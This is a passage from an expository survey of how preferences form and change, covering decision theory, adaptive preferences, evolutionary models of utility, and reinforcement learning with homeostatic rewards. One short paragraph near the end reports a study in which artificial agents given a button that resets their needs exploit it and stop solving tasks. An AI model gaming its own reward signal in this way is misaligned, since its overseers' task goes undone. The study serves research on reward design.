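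If the lawyer chooses this way, she needs a common scale for comparing the satisfactions of ambition and art, and she doesn't choose that scale. It is closer to the older idea of utility as felt pleasure than to a summary of choices. She chooses her preferences, but she doesn't choose how satisfying each set of them would be. Bernheim and colleagues offer their theory as a potential explanation of various observed phenomena. To test it directly, researchers would need a measure of satisfaction that doesn't come from the choices they want to explain.

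### Experiences whose value a person can't know beforehand

The lawyer knows in advance how much she would enjoy life as an artist. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people often can't know this about their biggest choices. Some experiences teach a person what something is like when she could only learn it by having the experience, such as tasting durian, a pungent tropical fruit, for the first time. Others change what she cares about most, and some, such as having a first child, typically do both.

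Paul argues that to choose rationally in the standard way, a person has to assign values to the possible outcomes. Many people want to decide whether to have a child by imagining what being a parent would be like for them. If nobody can know that before becoming a parent, they can't assign a value to being a parent, so they can't choose rationally on that basis.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that a person can be uncertain about her own utilities, just as she can about the weather. Suppose a woman assigns a value of 50 to remaining childless. Based on reports from parents like her, she thinks there is a 70% chance that having a child would be worth 80 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth 20. The expected value is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, which is more than 50, so she should have the child. She can calculate this without knowing what parenthood feels like, just as the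 celeriac eater could without knowing the flavour.

Paul thinks that people who decide this way give up something important, because they treat themselves as typical members of a group and set aside their own view of their future. She suggests that people can instead choose for the sake of revelation, by deciding whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they will become. This may describe well how some people choose, but it doesn't show that Pettigrew's calculation is irrational.

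A different weakness of the calculation is that parents' reports reflect the preferences they have as parents. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. His happiness would count in favour of parenthood in a survey, although his younger self might have been appalled by it. How much weight a person should give to preferences she doesn't yet have is a separate dispute.

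A first taste of durian or celeriac raises the question of whether the taster discovers a preference or forms a new one. A man who becomes a father discovers what parenthood is like, but he also acquires concerns he did not have before. He chose to become a father but did not choose those concerns, so he made his new values only in the sense that he did something he knew might change him.

### Aspiring to a value

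Agnes Callard objects to treating such changes as a single leap. In *Aspiration* (2018), she points out that people usually come to care about something by working at it over a long period. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. The music still puts her to sleep, so she promises herself chocolate if she stays awake to the end of a symphony.

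Someone learning to appreciate music might use chocolate to get herself through a symphony. Callard says that she acts on a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a value she only partly understands. Its near side is something that can move her now, such as the chocolate, and its far side is the value she hopes to appreciate later. She can't be acting on the full value of the music, since she doesn't grasp it yet, or only for the chocolate, since she could eat that without listening.

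A Humean could reply that the student must already want something, such as to be a cultured person, and is taking the means to it. Callard would call someone like that ambitious rather than aspiring. An ambitious student knows what she is after and can tell when she has it, whereas an aspiring student expects her idea of what she is after to improve, and expects to look back on her present reasons as inadequate. Callard thinks this answers an old puzzle about self-creation. A person's new values seem either to follow from her old ones, so that they aren't really new, or not to follow, so that they are arbitrary. In her view, the later values guide the change, because the student is trying to live up to someone she has not yet become.

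This also makes her different from the lawyer, who picks a worldview from a list of options with known values, and from Stigler and Becker's listener, who always wanted music appreciation and only gets better at producing it.

A worry about Callard's account is that many people look back with approval on changes that had nothing to do with learning. A recruit to a cult may also come to think that he used to be blind to what matters. To distinguish the music student from the recruit, we have to show that she is getting something right and he is not, and we can't do that just by asking them. The student makes herself into someone who cares about music in either case, but she also discovers its value only if music has a value that people can appreciate well or badly.

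### Learning from experience what matters

Elijah Millgram thinks that people learn what is worth wanting much as they learn other general facts. In *Practical Induction* (1997), he argues that a person can infer what matters in general from particular experiences that struck her as good or bad. For example, a woman may take a job for its salary and title, and find after a year that the title means nothing to her but that she loves teaching new colleagues. She concludes that teaching is worth pursuing and applies for different jobs.

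Millgram argues against the view that all practical reasoning works out means to ends a person already has. People constantly meet situations they had no desires about in advance. Someone who could reason only from her existing desires could not form sensible new ones or correct the old ones when they turned out badly.

Hume's defenders can say that the woman always wanted enjoyable work and has now learned which work she enjoys. Millgram answers that enjoyment is usually closer to evidence than to a goal. Someone who enjoys a conversation takes the enjoyment as a sign that it is going well, and isn't talking in order to produce enjoyment. This is a reasonable account of how enjoyment seems to many people, but both views predict that the woman will apply for teaching jobs, so we can't tell from her choices which is right.

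On Millgram's view, the woman discovers what matters rather than creating it, so she can be mistaken, and more experience can correct her. Srivastava and Schrater's agent also generalises from the past, but nothing makes its conclusions about an option's value right or wrong. Experience can correct the woman only if it leaves her judgement intact, and a drug such as heroin may change what its user counts as good.

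### Wants that shrink to fit what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The fox changes its belief about the grapes, not its taste for sweet ones, but Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to illustrate how preferences can change in the same way. People who can't have something often stop wanting it. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. He thinks it forms without the person's awareness, through a drive to reduce the frustration of wanting what she can't get.

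Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with character planning, in which someone deliberately shapes her desires to fit her circumstances, as the Stoics recommended. The two can produce similar wants, but he thinks character planners tend to find more to like in what they have, whereas people with adaptive preferences tend to belittle what they lack. He considers only the planner autonomous. He uses this distinction to criticise utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since a society could do well by that standard if it gave people so little that they stopped wanting more.

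Donald Bruckner replied in 2009 that a preference is not irrational merely because it adapted to circumstances. Someone who loses interest in a sports career after an injury may, on reflection, fully endorse the interests that replaced it. Her endorsement is some evidence for the new preference, but it would be stronger evidence if we knew that adaptation hadn't also shaped the standards she used.

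When a preference simply adapts, a process in the person produces it without her choosing it or discovering a value, though she may later mistake it for a discovery. Elster suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. Suppose a man who prefers the country moves to the city and comes to prefer the city. If he has to move back and comes to prefer the country again, his preference was only adapting to his circumstances. If he still prefers the city, he probably learned something by living there.

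A result of Bernheim and colleagues casts doubt on the second half of this test. The ambitious lawyer from the first table, with λ at 0.75, would not choose to become an artist. But suppose her firm bans working late for the next twenty evenings, and δ is 0.9. If she stays ambitious, each evening will be worth 2 during the ban, when she spends it on music, and 6 afterwards, for a discounted average of about 2.5. If she becomes an artist, every evening will be worth 4, so she converts, and she has no wish to go back when the ban ends. Her new preference outlasts the restriction that led to it, as a learned preference would, but she made it without learning anything, because she knew from the start what each life would be worth to her.

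## The view that evolution set the starting point

The lawyer who thinks about becoming an artist can choose a worldview but not how satisfying each life would be. Some economists think natural selection settled much of this before she was born. On their view, people start life wanting certain things because ancestors who wanted them left more descendants than those who didn't.

### Why selection would produce wants at all

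An animal could in principle inherit a fixed response to every situation and want nothing. In 1994 the game theorist Kenneth Binmore suggested why selection might favour wants, comparing selection to the owner of a firm and the individual to a manager she hires. The owner knows what she wants from the business but can't see what happens in it each day, so she leaves the daily decisions to the manager and pays him in a way that makes him want profits too. Selection doesn't literally know or want anything, but individuals whose wants lead to more offspring become more common, as long as the link between those wants and offspring lasts for enough generations.

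Robson and Robalino apply the comparison to a forager who divides her time among several foods and decides where to look for each. Suppose her fitness, or expected number of offspring, is √M + √T, where M and T are the amounts of meat and tubers she gets. A full day's hunting in the best place would yield 0.8 units of meat, and a full day's digging 0.2 units of tubers. Her fitness is highest when she hunts for 80% of her time, which gives √0.64 + √0.04 = 1. Then the herds move away and the two yields swap. If she had inherited a habit of hunting for 80% of the day, her fitness would fall to √0.16 + √0.16 = 0.8. With √M + √T as her inherited utility function, she would instead see that game was scarce, cut her hunting to 20% of the day, and keep her fitness at 1.

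The nutritional value of meat and tubers changes slowly enough for natural selection to shape a forager's preferences for them, but herds move too often for selection to do the same for where to hunt. In Dietrich and List's terms, the forager inherits her fundamental preferences and works out her derived ones from what she observes.

### Why people want food as well as descendants

Robson and Robalino show how selection can favor people born wanting things such as food over people who want only offspring and treat food as a means to having them. In their example, option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. Someone who cares only about offspring, and has no other information, tries each option once and commits to whichever produced more, tossing a coin if they tie. A does better in the trial with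 probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the two tie with probability 4/9, so she commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and to B with probability 1/3. On average she has 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9 offspring, compared with 5/3 for someone born preferring A. If the two types start out equally common, those born preferring A will be about twice as numerous as the others after ten generations.

More trials would help only slowly. After three trials of each option, she would still commit to B 21% of the time, and few people have enough children to run even that many trials. An inborn preference for A draws on the results of a great many ancestors.

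Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, accept that wanting only offspring would work for people who were born knowing everything their ancestors' history could teach them. But nobody, however clever, is born knowing, for example, that the match between two parents' immune systems affects their children's fitness. People do seem to like the smell of partners whose immune systems are compatible with their own, and this preference can guide their choice of partner without that knowledge.

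A taste for fat could work in the same way. Suppose a woman's fitness falls with the square of the distance between the amount of fat she eats and the best amount. Local signs, such as the weather, suggest that the best amount is t portions a week. Her ancestors' history suggests eight, and it is three times as reliable. The best estimate is then (t + 3 × 8)/4, which is seven portions if t is 4. If she cared only about offspring and went by local signs, she would eat four. Suppose instead that she has this utility function, where x is the number of portions she eats:

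U = −(x − t)² − 3(x − 8)²

The first term is her own estimate of how fat affects her fitness, and the second is a liking for fat for its own sake. She will eat seven portions without knowing anything about her ancestors. If a cold winter raises t to 12, she will eat nine, which is again the best estimate.

Rayo and Robson prove more generally that, under certain conditions, people will always take the best action if their utility is their offspring plus a separate term for each thing they do or consume. If their utility were offspring alone, they would generally choose wrongly. By her own estimate, the woman gives up some expected offspring to eat more fat. If she asked herself why she wanted the fat, she might find no further reason. Hume thought that ultimate ends were like this, and Rayo and Robson's model suggests where some of them could have come from.

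### Utility that shifts with circumstances

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that selection should often favour utilities that shift, although some, like the woman's liking for fat, could stay the same for life. His reason is that brains, like measuring instruments, can register only so many differences. Someone measuring an unknown voltage has to set the meter's range first. If the range is too high, the needle doesn't move, and if it is too low, the needle jumps to the top.

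Suppose a forager has to choose between two berry patches, whose yields are independent draws from the same distribution. All she can tell is whether each yield is above or below some threshold. If the two fall on different sides, she picks the better patch. If they fall on the same side, she can't tell them apart and picks the worse one half the time. Let F be the probability that a yield falls below the threshold. Her chance of a mistake is

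½F² + ½(1 − F)²

which is smallest when F is ½. The best place for the threshold is therefore the median yield, and she then makes a mistake 25% of the time.

With N thresholds, there are N + 1 intervals, and she can go wrong only when both yields fall in the same one. If the intervals have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, her chance of a mistake is ½(p₁² + p₂² + …). The probabilities must add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at 1/(N + 1). Her error rate is then

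½ × (N + 1) × 1/(N + 1)² = 1/(2(N + 1))

With nine thresholds, this is 5%. The thresholds are equally spaced in probability rather than in number of berries, so they are closer together where yields are common. If we take her utility to be the number of thresholds a yield passes, it roughly measures the yield's rank among those she is likely to meet.

This is why her utility should shift when her circumstances do. Suppose yields have been spread evenly between 0 and 100 berries, and she has a single threshold at 50. In a better year, they run from 50 to 150. Every patch now looks good to her, so she does no better than guessing. Moving the threshold to 100 would bring her error rate back to 25%. Robson and Robalino describe a simple rule that would do this by raising the threshold a little after every yield above it and lowering it a little after every yield below it. The threshold settles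 near the median, where rises and falls are equally common, and she doesn't need to know the distribution.

Some mistakes harm fitness more than others, so selection wouldn't simply minimise their number. *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (2009) shows that the best utility function is steepest where people have to choose often and where mistakes do the most harm.

If people feel utility as happiness, which Robson and Robalino suggest only tentatively, the model predicts the hedonic treadmill, in which happiness drifts back towards its old level after life improves. They simulated an agent with nine thresholds whose outcomes were at first spread evenly between 0 and 1. Such an agent passes 4.5 thresholds on average. After 20,000 periods, outcomes improved permanently, to an average of about 0.83. With its old thresholds, the agent would pass about 7.8. As the thresholds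 adjusted, average utility sank back to its original level, although outcomes stayed at their new, higher level.

Steady improvement has a more lasting effect, because the thresholds never catch up. Suppose a single threshold moves up one unit after each outcome above it and down one unit after each outcome below it, while outcomes rise by 0.2 units per period on average. The threshold can keep pace only if 60% of outcomes continue to land above it and 40% below. Robson and Robalino think this could be one reason wages rise with length of service even in jobs like driving intercity buses, where long experience seems to add little to output.

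Surveys of happiness are weak evidence for shifting utilities, since people may just change what they mean by "7 out of 10". Robson cites a 1949 experiment by David Zeaman that avoids this problem. Rats trained to run for a small reward and then switched to a large one ran faster than rats that had received the large reward all along. Rats switched from the large reward to the small one ran more slowly than rats that had always received the small one.

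A utility function that depended only on the present reward would not explain the rats' speed, but one that also depended on past rewards might. Similarly, a person could be born with a permanent rule for adjusting her thresholds, but the utilities it produces at any time would depend on her experiences.

### Expecting to be happier in California

People don't always foresee that they will adapt to their circumstances. In 1998 David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan expected people in Los Angeles to be more satisfied with life, but students in the two places reported similar satisfaction. Psychologists distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which people get after making it. Schkade and Kahneman thought a gap between the two kinds of utility could lead people to make mistakes.

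Economists have tried to explain why selection might produce such a gap. In 2007 Luis Rayo and Gary Becker modelled happiness as having upper and lower limits, and assumed that people can't reliably distinguish levels that are very close together. Under these constraints, selection favours happiness that responds sharply to differences among the results a person is likely to get. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) extends the model to two choices in a row and concludes that people who foresee their own adaptation can end up with lower fitness.

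Suppose a woman can move to a fertile valley, which adds 10 units to her fitness, or stay where she is, which adds 6. She then hunts, which adds another 5 on average if she hunts as well as she can, depending on luck. While she is deciding, she expects to be happy if her total exceeds 15 and unhappy otherwise. She is much more likely to exceed 15 in the valley, so she moves. If she had stayed, a target of 15 would have been so far out of reach that hunting well would hardly have affected her mood, and she might have hunted carelessly. Selection therefore favours a target that drops to 6 + 5 = 11 if she stays. She will then be happy about half the time wherever she lives.

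If she knew this in advance, her future happiness would give her no reason to move, and she would lose 4 units of fitness. She has more descendants if she wrongly believes that the valley will make her happier.

The example assumes that her feelings about the move depend only on the final outcome. If arriving in the valley made her happy in itself, she would move without any false belief. Robson and Samuelson accept that immediate rewards would be enough when a first choice doesn't affect what is best to do later. But many choices, such as whether to spend years learning a skill, mean giving up something now for better prospects, and someone whose utility depended only on immediate results would make them badly.

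A person who moves to California and finds that she is no happier may think she has discovered what she really values. On Robson and Samuelson's account, her earlier hopes and her later feelings are equally part of what she inherited, and they guide different choices. It explains how false hopes could have raised her ancestors' fitness. Moving could still be a bad decision for her if she moved to become happier.

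### Risks that everyone shares

Selection may also have affected how people feel about taking the same risk as everyone around them. Suppose each animal of one type has one or three offspring with equal probability, independently of the others. A large population of this type doubles every generation, so it grows 2¹⁰ = 1,024-fold in ten generations. Animals of a second type face the same odds, but their luck depends on the weather, so in any generation they all have one offspring or all have three. After five good generations and five bad ones, their population has grown only 3⁵ = 243-fold. A third type that averages 1.9 offspring in every generation would grow about 613-fold.

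The third type outgrows the second but not the first. Selection therefore favours animals that choose the gamble over a steady 1.9 offspring when their luck is independent, but choose the steady 1.9 when everyone shares the same luck. Each animal's own odds are the same in both cases, so a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function over its own offspring can't represent this pattern. Robson and Robalino report a 2001 model in which the most successful type maximises its own offspring relative to everyone else's, so good luck is worth more when others have bad luck.

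Robson describes an extreme case in which winters are equally likely to be snowy or clear. Animals that turn white in autumn die if the winter is clear, and those that stay dark die if it snows. A type that always turns white will eventually die out, and so will one that always stays dark. But if each animal turns white with a probability of 50%, half of the population will survive each winter. Each animal has a 50% chance of surviving whatever it does, so randomizing doesn't improve its own chances.

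In 2024 Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino tested whether people dislike shared risks more than independent ones. Each subject chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, and a laser then fired at a random height. She earned money for each box if the laser missed her stack and nothing if it hit. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes. Subjects who faced the laser alone stacked 19.5 on average, which is a normal amount of caution.

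In one version, each subject's choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, and a single laser shot decided what all of them earned. Subjects took less risk than before, even though their own odds were the same. They might just have disliked gambling with other people's money, so in another version they chose only for themselves while seeing the stacks of 30 others who faced the same shot. They were again more cautious than when alone. In a third version, the subject's stack hung from the ceiling, so she tended to win when the others lost. The extra caution disappeared. Subjects took slightly more risk than when alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

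The size of the effect is unclear. Robson and Robalino say that the drop in risk-taking when subjects chose for the group is comparable to the difference between men and women. But they report that their measure of risk attitudes changed by 0.0118 from a starting value of 0.738. That would be only about a fifth of a box, so the 0.0118 figure may be a misprint.

The experiment supports the prediction but doesn't show that the aversion is inborn, because someone who had learned to enjoy being ahead of others would make the same choices. Sharing a risk with 30 strangers also makes almost no difference to the growth of a large population, so if the aversion is inborn, the subjects would have to be following an inherited rule of thumb.

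The prediction depends on how animals reproduce. In 2013 Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes showed that shared risk is no worse than independent risk if animals breed and die continuously, at rates that don't depend on their age. A population that grows at 2% a year half the time and 6% the other half then does as well as one that always grows at 4%. Robson and Samuelson replied in 2019 that the two kinds of risk generally do differ in their effects when age matters, for example because animals have to grow up before they can breed. They found that populations usually grow faster under independent risk, but not always.

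### Whether people inherit a utility function

These models show that certain utility functions would have been useful, but not that people have them. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen complains that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors faced problems like repeated gambles between two unknown options. Robson also doesn't show that they ever competed with creatures whose every choice was fixed in advance.

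One of Robson's arguments is that a utility function requires less information than fixed responses. To choose correctly between any two of 100 foods, an animal with fixed responses would need an instruction for each of 4,950 pairs, but an animal with a utility function needs only 100 numbers and the ability to compare them. Vromen asks why fixed responses would have to work pair by pair, and points out that comparing utilities takes effort every time. He also thinks Robson assumes what he set out to explain, because in one of Robson's models the successful individuals already feel utilities and can keep a running total of them. In Vromen's view, the model explains why intelligence would help creatures that have wants, but not how they came to have them.

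Vromen prefers a third possibility, which he takes from evolutionary psychologists and Gerd Gigerenzer's research group. People may have inherited many specialised mechanisms, such as one for avoiding predators and one for choosing mates. For example, people do much better at a difficult logic puzzle when it involves catching someone who cheats on a social agreement, which some psychologists take as evidence of a mechanism for detecting cheats. Different situations would switch different mechanisms on and off, so behaviour could be flexible without a fixed utility function. The mechanisms would produce desires, among other things. This would fit well with the evidence that people construct preferences when they have to choose.

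Robson and Robalino's example of options A and B avoids part of the complaint about circularity, because the successful type needs only an inborn preference for A, not the ability to add up payoffs. In the threshold model, too, people don't need to inherit a complete list of utilities. Even if behaviour depends on specialised mechanisms, an animal that is both hungry and afraid still has to do one thing or the other, so it needs some way to weigh food against danger. Robson and Robalino mention that pleasures as different as food and music involve similar brain circuits, which suggests a common scale. But a common scale wouldn't guarantee coherent preferences, because an option's value could still depend on which mechanisms the situation had activated.

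### Where fitness and utility come apart

Even if selection shaped people's utility functions, the choice that gives a person the most utility may not give her the most descendants. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, argues that selection and rational choice lead to the same outcome only when three conditions hold.

Fitness and utility have to rank the options in the same order. They often won't in a species with as much culture as ours, because people also pick up preferences that are popular or entertaining, even when these do nothing for their fitness. A local search for the best option must also give the same result as a global one. Selection works by small improvements and can get stuck at a trait that is only better than similar ones, whereas an ideally rational person compares everything available.

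Schulz's remaining condition concerns cases that involve more than one utility function. Fitness is always measured in expected offspring, so biologists can compare it before and after a change. For example, prairie dogs dig tunnels to escape extreme temperatures, and we can ask whether this gives them more offspring than evolving a tolerance for heat and cold would. Similarly, when a person stops wanting what she can't have, her wants match the world better. But standard utility theory gives us no unit for comparing her utility before and after, just as it gave none for comparing the lawyer's worldviews. So even if marrying and staying with one partner turned out to be best for human fitness, it wouldn't follow that people would get more utility by coming to prefer the partner they have. Schulz allows that a physiological measure, such as the strength of pleasure, might provide a unit in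 some cases.

Maximizing utility may also no longer maximize fitness when the environment changes. Suppose the woman whose ancestors did best on eight portions of fat now lives in a city, and her doctor tells her, correctly, that the best amount is three. With the utility function she inherited, she will eat (3 + 3 × 8)/4 = 6.75 portions. She has no false beliefs about fat, so more information wouldn't change her diet. Rayo and Robson point out that whole societies had fewer children as their incomes rose. They take this as a sign that people readily give up expected offspring for other things they want.

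The fall in the birth rate is what we should expect if selection gave people a desire for things like food and comfort, which used to lead to offspring, and circumstances then changed. But the birth rate could also have fallen because people learned new wants from each other, so the fall doesn't show how many of their wants are inborn.

Inborn wants are also likely to be fairly general. As Robson and Samuelson point out, natural selection had no time to attach utility to a drive-through breakfast, but it could make satisfying hunger rewarding. Similarly, if the celeriac eater was born liking sweet, nutty flavours, it may be because foods with those flavours nourished her ancestors.

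## How inborn rewards and lifetime learning combine

Someone born with a liking for sweet, nutty flavours still has to learn that celeriac tastes that way. By the time she knows where to get it, she may also care about things her ancestors never encountered, such as a certain restaurant or the money to eat there. Reinforcement learning, a theory of how animals and machines learn from rewards, explains how a few inborn likings could lead to many others. A reward here is a signal that makes whatever led to it more likely to happen again.

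### How a neutral cue becomes valuable

In temporal-difference learning, an agent keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward will follow each situation. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r on the way, it corrects the estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between how well things are turning out and how well the agent expected them to. The learning rate α sets how far each error moves the estimate, and γ gives less weight to later rewards.

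Suppose a light comes on, then a bell rings, then the animal gets food worth 1 unit of reward. Let the learning rate α be 0.5 and the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let both cues start with a value of zero. On the first trial, the bell still has a value of zero when it follows the light, so the light's value doesn't change. Food then follows the bell, which gives an error of 1 and raises the bell's value to 0.5. On the second trial, the light leads to a bell worth 0.5, so the error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the light's value rises to 0.225.

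| Trial | Value of the light afterwards | Value of the bell afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

After many trials, the bell's value is nearly 1 and the light's is nearly 0.9, although food never came directly after the light. Anything that reliably came before the light would gain value in the same way.

An agent's rewards, the values it has learned and the choices it makes can all differ. If the food stops arriving, the animal gets no more reward, but the light's learned value falls only gradually, over repeated disappointments. An agent can also choose an action it values less. In a common version of this learning, called Q-learning, the agent learns a value for each action, usually takes the one with the highest value, and occasionally acts at random in case it has missed something. If it acts at random 10% of the time and has two actions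 to choose from, it will choose the one it values less 5% of the time.

On this view, the woman in the celeriac case may have been born with a disposition to find that flavour rewarding, and if so, she discovered that disposition. The value she attached to celeriac itself formed at the table.

### Simulated animals with inherited goals

In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world in which both inborn goals and learned behaviour could develop. As Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, agents moved around a grid containing food, predators and hiding places, and each had two small neural networks. The evaluation network scored the agent's current situation. The agent inherited this network and could never change it, so it amounted to a set of inborn goals. The action network determined where the agent moved. The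 agent inherited this network's starting settings but adjusted them during its life, depending on whether its last move had raised or lowered the score.

Ackley and Littman did not program in any measure of success. Agents that found enough food and escaped predators had offspring, with some mutations, and the rest died. Populations that could both learn and evolve survived longest, followed closely by those that could only learn. Those that could only evolve died out much sooner.

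Early in a run, nearly all the agents inherited the goal of being near food, while their inherited movements varied. Later, agents were born already approaching food, and the goal began to vary because they no longer had to learn this behaviour from it. Ackley and Littman also reported an effect they called shielding, in which good inborn behaviour protects bad inborn goals from selection. An onlooker who saw such an agent walk towards food could wrongly infer that it was born valuing food.

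Ackley and Littman reported few of their settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt their world and ran each type of population 4,000 times, stopping each run at 2,000 steps. Populations that learned and evolved lasted 1,075 steps on average, and those that only learned lasted 1,015. Those that only evolved lasted 837, fewer steps than agents that moved at random (864). Inheritance added only about 60 steps to learning alone, whereas replacing the neural networks with short lists of rules added about 200. But 2,000 steps gave selection little time to work, and Ackley and Littman saw some of their effects only after millions of steps.

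### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

We might expect selection to favour animals that find rewarding exactly what raises their fitness. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) tested this by fixing a learner, a set of environments and a measure of fitness, then searching for the reward function that produced the highest average fitness.

In one experiment, a simulated animal lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another, and these locations differed from one lifetime to the next. The animal gained a point of fitness for every step it was not hungry, and it became hungry again one step after each meal. Drinking earned no points, but the animal couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again.

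Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Animals rewarded only for not being hungry did very badly. The best reward function also penalized thirst, giving −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. When not being thirsty was too rewarding, animals avoided thirst but ate too little.

With unlimited time, an animal rewarded only for eating should also learn to drink, because Q-learning eventually finds the best behaviour for whatever reward it is given. But value travels back slowly from a reward, as it did from the food to the light. Suppose the water is five moves from the food. The first meal makes only eating valuable. If the animal walks straight from the water to the food each time, it needs six more successful trips before any of that value reaches drinking. On about 41% of trips, it will also get thirsty again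 before it arrives, since its chance of lasting five moves is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If relief from thirst is itself rewarding, the animal learns something from its first drink.

Small penalties also help by encouraging exploration. An animal that gets −0.05 for most of what it does will come to rate the actions it has tried below those it hasn't, which start near zero. More generally, *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, treats the choice of reward as a way to make up for an agent's limited computing resources.

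In another experiment, the animal could eat only by opening a closed box and grabbing the food on the next step. In one condition, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps, which was half the animal's life. Even so, the best of about 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box less unpleasant than a closed one. Animals with this reward spent that time opening empty boxes, and they were ready when food appeared. Before then, their behavior would have looked something like curiosity, with no benefit to fitness.

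Singh and colleagues conclude that an inborn reward can capture facts that hold in every environment, such as that drinking makes eating possible, while learned values capture facts specific to the animal's own environment, such as which corner has the water. The best reward may also change with age. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up an evolutionary search for how the weights on an agent's rewards should shift as it develops, without favouring any order in advance.

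### How the state of the body changes reward

Food is usually more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, explain this by defining reward as movement towards a healthy bodily state. They suppose that the body has an ideal level, h*, for each of several quantities, such as glucose and water. An animal's drive is a measure of how far it is from all of them:

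D = (Σ|hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

An outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive, D. The numbers n and m control how steeply D rises with distance from the ideal.

If n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortfall. An animal that is 5 units short of food and eats 2 units gets a reward of 25 − 9 = 16. If it was only 3 units short, the same meal gives 9 − 1 = 8. If it was already full, the meal takes it past the ideal and the reward is −4. If the animal is 5 units short of both food and water, the meal reduces its drive only from about 35.4 to 26.6, so thirst cuts the reward for eating from 16 to about 8.8.

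Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the ideal over time, as long as it gives less weight to later rewards than to earlier ones. Without that discounting, it would lose nothing by starving for a while and making up for it later.

The brain can't wait for digestion before it registers a reward, so they suppose that it estimates a food's effect from taste and smell. This would explain why animals like saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. The idea also fits an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. They learned to peck if the water went into their mouths, but not if a tube carried it straight to their stomachs. Yet the total amount of water they received, by either route, determined when they stopped pecking.

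In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge showed how quickly bodily state can change what an animal wants. Their rats learned that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and they kept away from the lever. The experimenters then induced salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, before tasting the salt again.

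A stored value, updated as in the table above, would have stayed negative until the rats tasted salt again. The rats must have remembered what the lever predicted and worked out its value from their current need for salt. One version of Keramati and Gutkin's model can do this. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* also applies their theory to the brain's response to salt, which depends on whether the body needs it.

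The rats did not discover an existing liking for the lever, but their new preference wasn't arbitrary. We could describe them as always having had one fixed utility function, defined over salt and bodily state together. Stigler and Becker treated musical skill in the same way, but here an experimenter can measure the added variable, bodily state, with a blood test.

A reward of this kind works only as well as the signals it depends on. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) gave artificial agents four needs, which they could relieve by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. An automated search set the strength of each need and how fast it returned. The best reward it found helped agents on a task not used in the search, though only 4 of 20 solved it. All 20 solved it with a hand-designed reward adapted to the task.

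Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks with an extra button that set all their needs to zero. Their average success rate over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14. The search had never included such a button, so it could not have favoured rewards that discouraged agents from pressing it, just as natural selection had no opportunity to prepare people for heroin.

### Dopamine and the dispute over value

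The prediction error in temporal-difference learning closely resembles the activity of dopamine neurons, which fire more when an animal gets more reward than it expected and less when it gets less. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) tested whether these neurons measure the surprise in the amount of juice or in its utility. They gave two monkeys unexpected juice and also showed them cues for three 50–50 gambles: 0.1 or 0.4 ml of juice, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml. In each gamble, the larger amount was 0.15 ml above the average.

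The neurons' response to these pleasant surprises was about twice as strong for the middle gamble as for the others. An extra drop of juice in that gamble added most to the utility implied by the monkeys' choices. If the neurons had responded only to the amount of juice, the responses should all have been the same. Stauffer and colleagues then fed the recorded responses into a temporal-difference model. It learned to assign a higher value to the riskier of two gambles with the same average reward, as the monkeys did.

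Dopamine responses matched the utility curve only when rewards were better than expected. Across the recorded neurons, responses to worse-than-expected rewards did not significantly follow the curve, perhaps because dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest and have little room to slow down. Stauffer and colleagues say their data cannot show that dopamine neurons are the original source of the brain's utilities.

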